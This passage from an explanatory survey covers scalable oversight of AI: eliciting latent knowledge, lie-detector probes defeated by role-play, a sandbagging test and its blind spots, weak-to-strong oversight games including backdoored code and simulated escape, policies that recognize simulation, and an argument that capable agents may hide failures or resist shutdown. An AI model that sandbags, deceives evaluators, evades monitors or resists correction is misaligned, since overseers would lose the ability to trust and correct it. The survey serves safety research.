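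The predictor probably contains the missing fact, because it has to represent the tampering somehow to forecast what the camera will show afterward. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of extracting such facts *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Their first idea is to add a *reporter*, a network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on simple cases where they know the answer.

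Two very different reporters can do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into terms people use. For example, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, and the translator would turn this into "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The table compares them in an idealized case.

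| | Matches the training labels if people make no mistakes | Matches them if people mislabel 1% of cases | Correct after tampering that nobody can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Human simulator | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Both reporters fit the training data equally well if the labels are perfect. With a few mistakes in the labels, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them. It is an open question which reporter training would produce in practice. Christiano and colleagues consider a method to have failed if they can describe a plausible case where it produces the wrong reporter. This standard is demanding, and a method that fails it could still work in most real systems.

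One strategy in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two worlds that produce identical videos, although the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds, while a direct translator can give different ones, so training could reward a reporter whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by basing its answers on something irrelevant, such as the voltage in a wire.

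*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the problem using causal diagrams of what the AI system and the people can each observe. It describes the same danger, that a system trained to answer questions may naturally generalize to giving answers that people would judge to be true.

### Tests on language models

Researchers can study ELK in language models by asking about facts that a model knows and then giving it a reason to say something else. The easiest case is a model with no such reason. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's beliefs from many of its responses and compared them with a single request for a probability. For the best models, the single answer gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set, but it was much less informative for weak models. The trend is encouraging, but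 it mainly shows that capable models are consistent, which a human simulator could be too.

Other researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing a character who denies facts. To ensure that the model knew a fact, the researchers first asked it the question five times in its normal role as an assistant and kept only questions it answered consistently and correctly. They report that role-play can defeat the probes and that some of them rely on spurious correlations.

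*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that a truth probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. In the study, a second probe could distinguish falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed from other falsehoods, using a direction in the model's internal activity nearly unrelated to the truth probe's. This suggests that a model can represent what is true separately from what a certain group of people would believe, which is what a direct translator needs. A developer would still have to know which of the two a probe had found.

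*Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second, "honest" persona that reviews what the main one has said. In informal tests outside the training data, the persona disclosed a model's political bias and reported misbehavior in longer conversations. The researchers already knew about the bias, so they could confirm that disclosure.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality and tells it which kind it is facing. After training, developers would ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Ideally, the model would learn what changes as evaluators improve and continue the pattern. But nobody can provide training examples from an ideal evaluator, so the model might instead learn to satisfy the best evaluator it encountered.

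Researchers can check these methods only on questions with known answers, as in the experiments that trained scorers on easy mathematics problems and tested them on hard ones. The methods may well work on other questions too, but the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only to questions where nobody can check the answer.

### Correcting for what evaluators believed

A developer could also accept that people will sometimes be fooled and try to correct for it. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting each rating in light of what the evaluator believed.

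Suppose an evaluator gives a coding assistant 3 points for three finished tasks, but only 1 point when one of the three has a bug. Each finished task is then worth 1 point, and each bug subtracts 2. The assistant later finishes three tasks with two bugs that the evaluator doesn't notice, and gets 3 points. Taken literally, this rating rewards hidden bugs. But if the developer knows that the evaluator believed the work was free of bugs, the developer can treat the rating as a judgment of bug-free work and score the actual work at 3 − 4 = −1.

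The correction requires two models, one of what the evaluator believed and one of what was true. Lang and Forré tentatively suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model, adapted to mimic the evaluator's beliefs, for the first. The human simulator, which was the failure in the vault example, would be useful here. The second could be a world model, as in RLHS, but the ELK problem returns if its account of the facts is wrong.

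Some ambiguity can remain even with two perfect models. If the evaluator never notices a bug in any of the examples, the ratings contain no information about how bad bugs are.

### Treating the overseen model as the world

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026), from the research lab Transluce, applies the idea of a world model to AI oversight. Transluce wants to train an AI assistant that predicts how another AI system, the *subject model*, behaves. In this setup, the subject model is the world, an action is a change to its prompt, training or internal activity, and an observation is a reading of its output or internal activity.

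Each training example is a short computer program that runs an experiment on the subject model. One such program checks for *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse on a test. It generates tasks, gives the subject model each task with and without a label saying that it is a safety evaluation, and has another language model rate the skill of the replies from 0 to 10. It counts the result as sandbagging if the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label. The assistant learns to work backward from such a result to the kinds of task that produce it. A user could then ask which kinds of task the subject model sandbags on and run the experiment to check the answer.

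In a September talk, *Oversight Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2026) presented Transluce's plan to train on about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each. Transluce argues that the training data "can never be 'wrong'", because running the program gives the true result. The plan has several stages, starting with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on single tasks, and has produced no results yet.

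This world is unusually easy to measure because developers can restart the subject model as often as they like, change one thing at a time and read its internal activity, none of which is possible with a customer or an economy. But the claim about the training data is true only in the sense that the program correctly records what the judge said, and the judge may be wrong about how skillful a reply is. The sandbagging program also misses a model that can detect a test without the label, because that model does equally badly on both versions of a task.

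The assistant also predicts only the subject model, so it could correctly predict that the model will recommend a drug without knowing what the drug does to patients. It would have to work alongside an ordinary world model.

### When the overseer is weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker language models can oversee stronger ones. They set up four games between a "Guard", which tries to maintain oversight, and a "Houdini", which tries to escape it:

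- In *Mafia*, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In *Debate*, two models argue for opposite answers, and the Guard judges which is right.
- In *Backdoor Code*, Houdini hides a malicious function in a program, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In *Wargames*, Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a company, and the Guard plays its monitor.

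They gave each model separate Elo ratings for its play as Guard and as Houdini. A player rated 400 Elo points below its opponent wins about 9% of games. They then estimated that if Houdini's *general* ability were 400 points above the Guard's, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Debate did best partly because more capable models were better judges but no better at deceiving judges as debaters.

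These figures already allow for bridging the gap in several steps. In *nested* oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply. The table shows their formula's results for a 400-point gap in three invented games, assuming that general ability helps both sides equally.

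| Guard's advantage when both sides are equally capable | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Smaller steps help a little when the game favors the Guard and hurt when it doesn't. The Guard's advantage matters much more than the number of steps. A reliable world model could increase that advantage, for instance by helping the Guard predict what a suspicious plan would lead to.

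Wargames shows what can go wrong when the world model is weak. The narrator, a language model called Gemini 2.0 Flash, served as a text world model by deciding what happened after each side's moves. It reused one invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, in 12% of the transcripts. More capable Houdinis did not escape more often. Engels and colleagues suggest this is because all the models used similar strategies, but the narrator may also have been unable to recognize a better plan. They caution that simulated escape is very different from real escape.

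A good overseer should also make honesty pay. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, note that a judge who believes everything looks very accurate as long as the AI system is honest. They instead measure how much better an AI system scores by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

$$\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}}$$

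Here p is the probability that the judge assigns to the answer the system argues for. The credulous judge gets 0. In a small test on 100 school mathematics problems, Debate had the highest score. Letting the judge question a single adviser did worse than having the judge answer alone, apparently because the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. A similar measure could help with world models, since a training signal should reward a policy less when it succeeds only in the simulation.

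### Policies that recognize the simulation

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system could pass its safety tests by detecting features that occur only in tests. A policy trained in a world model could do the same without any intention to deceive. For example, comma.ai's driving policy learned to steer by distortions that existed only in its simulator. A more capable policy might work out that it is in a simulation and that its developers are watching. A late version of o3 studied by Højmark and colleagues kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed its grader rewarded, so believing it is in a simulation could plausibly affect a policy's behavior too.

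If a policy can always tell simulation from reality, its score in the world model says nothing about how it will behave in reality. Training has rewarded only its behavior in simulation. If the policy can't always tell, there is a limit to how much its behavior can differ. For any one decision,

$$|P_{\text{real}}(\text{misbehaves})-P_{\text{sim}}(\text{misbehaves})|\;\le\;d$$

where d is the total variation distance between what the policy sees beforehand in simulation and in reality. Given equal numbers of simulated and real cases, the best possible detector is right in a share (1+d)/2 of them. If that share is 55%, d is 0.1, and misbehavior can be at most 10 percentage points more common in reality. If it is 95%, the limit is 90 points.

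The simulated customers described earlier would be easy to detect because they were much more polite than people. If messages were independent, an agent that only counted polite messages would correctly tell simulated customers from people about 88% of the time after ten messages, at the politeness rates measured for GPT-4o and for people, which would put d at 0.76 or more. A developer can't easily find the true value of d, because a capable policy may notice clues that every available detector misses.

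Several methods described earlier for other purposes would also make detection harder. Starting rollouts from real images removes some clues, and an information bottleneck filters out others. Random variation, as in MonoRace's simulator, can make reality look like another simulation. Developers can also build tests that resemble real use. In a discussion of *Oversight Assistants: Turning Compute into Understanding*, an earlier post on the Transluce approach, one commenter suggests using AI investigators to create realistic honeypots, situations that tempt a model to misbehave. The commenter also expects a powerful enough overseer to catch scheming, and considers overseers less risky because they can be much smaller than the models they watch. But if developers also train the subject model on the overseer's verdicts, that model may learn what the overseer misses.

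Another problem arises if a policy can exploit errors in the world model that its designers can't recognize. Refitting worked for Swift and Ace because their engineers could see the failures and fix the simulators. Suppose a policy has 100 ways to exploit a world model and people can recognize 95 of them. After developers fix those 95, the tests show no failures, but the policy can still exploit the other five.

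Byrnes argues that the usual cycle of training an agent, watching it and fixing what goes wrong will eventually fail for a different reason. An agent that plans well enough would treat being shut down or edited as another obstacle, and might hide its failures until the developers could no longer intervene. This risk depends on the agent having long-term goals, and rewarding it only for results over the next hour would remove much of the reason for such plans. Some of Silver's DeepMind colleagues have studied a related method, MONA, that discourages long-term plans people can't understand. Byrnes thinks MONA is too limiting because it also gives up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton hope for.
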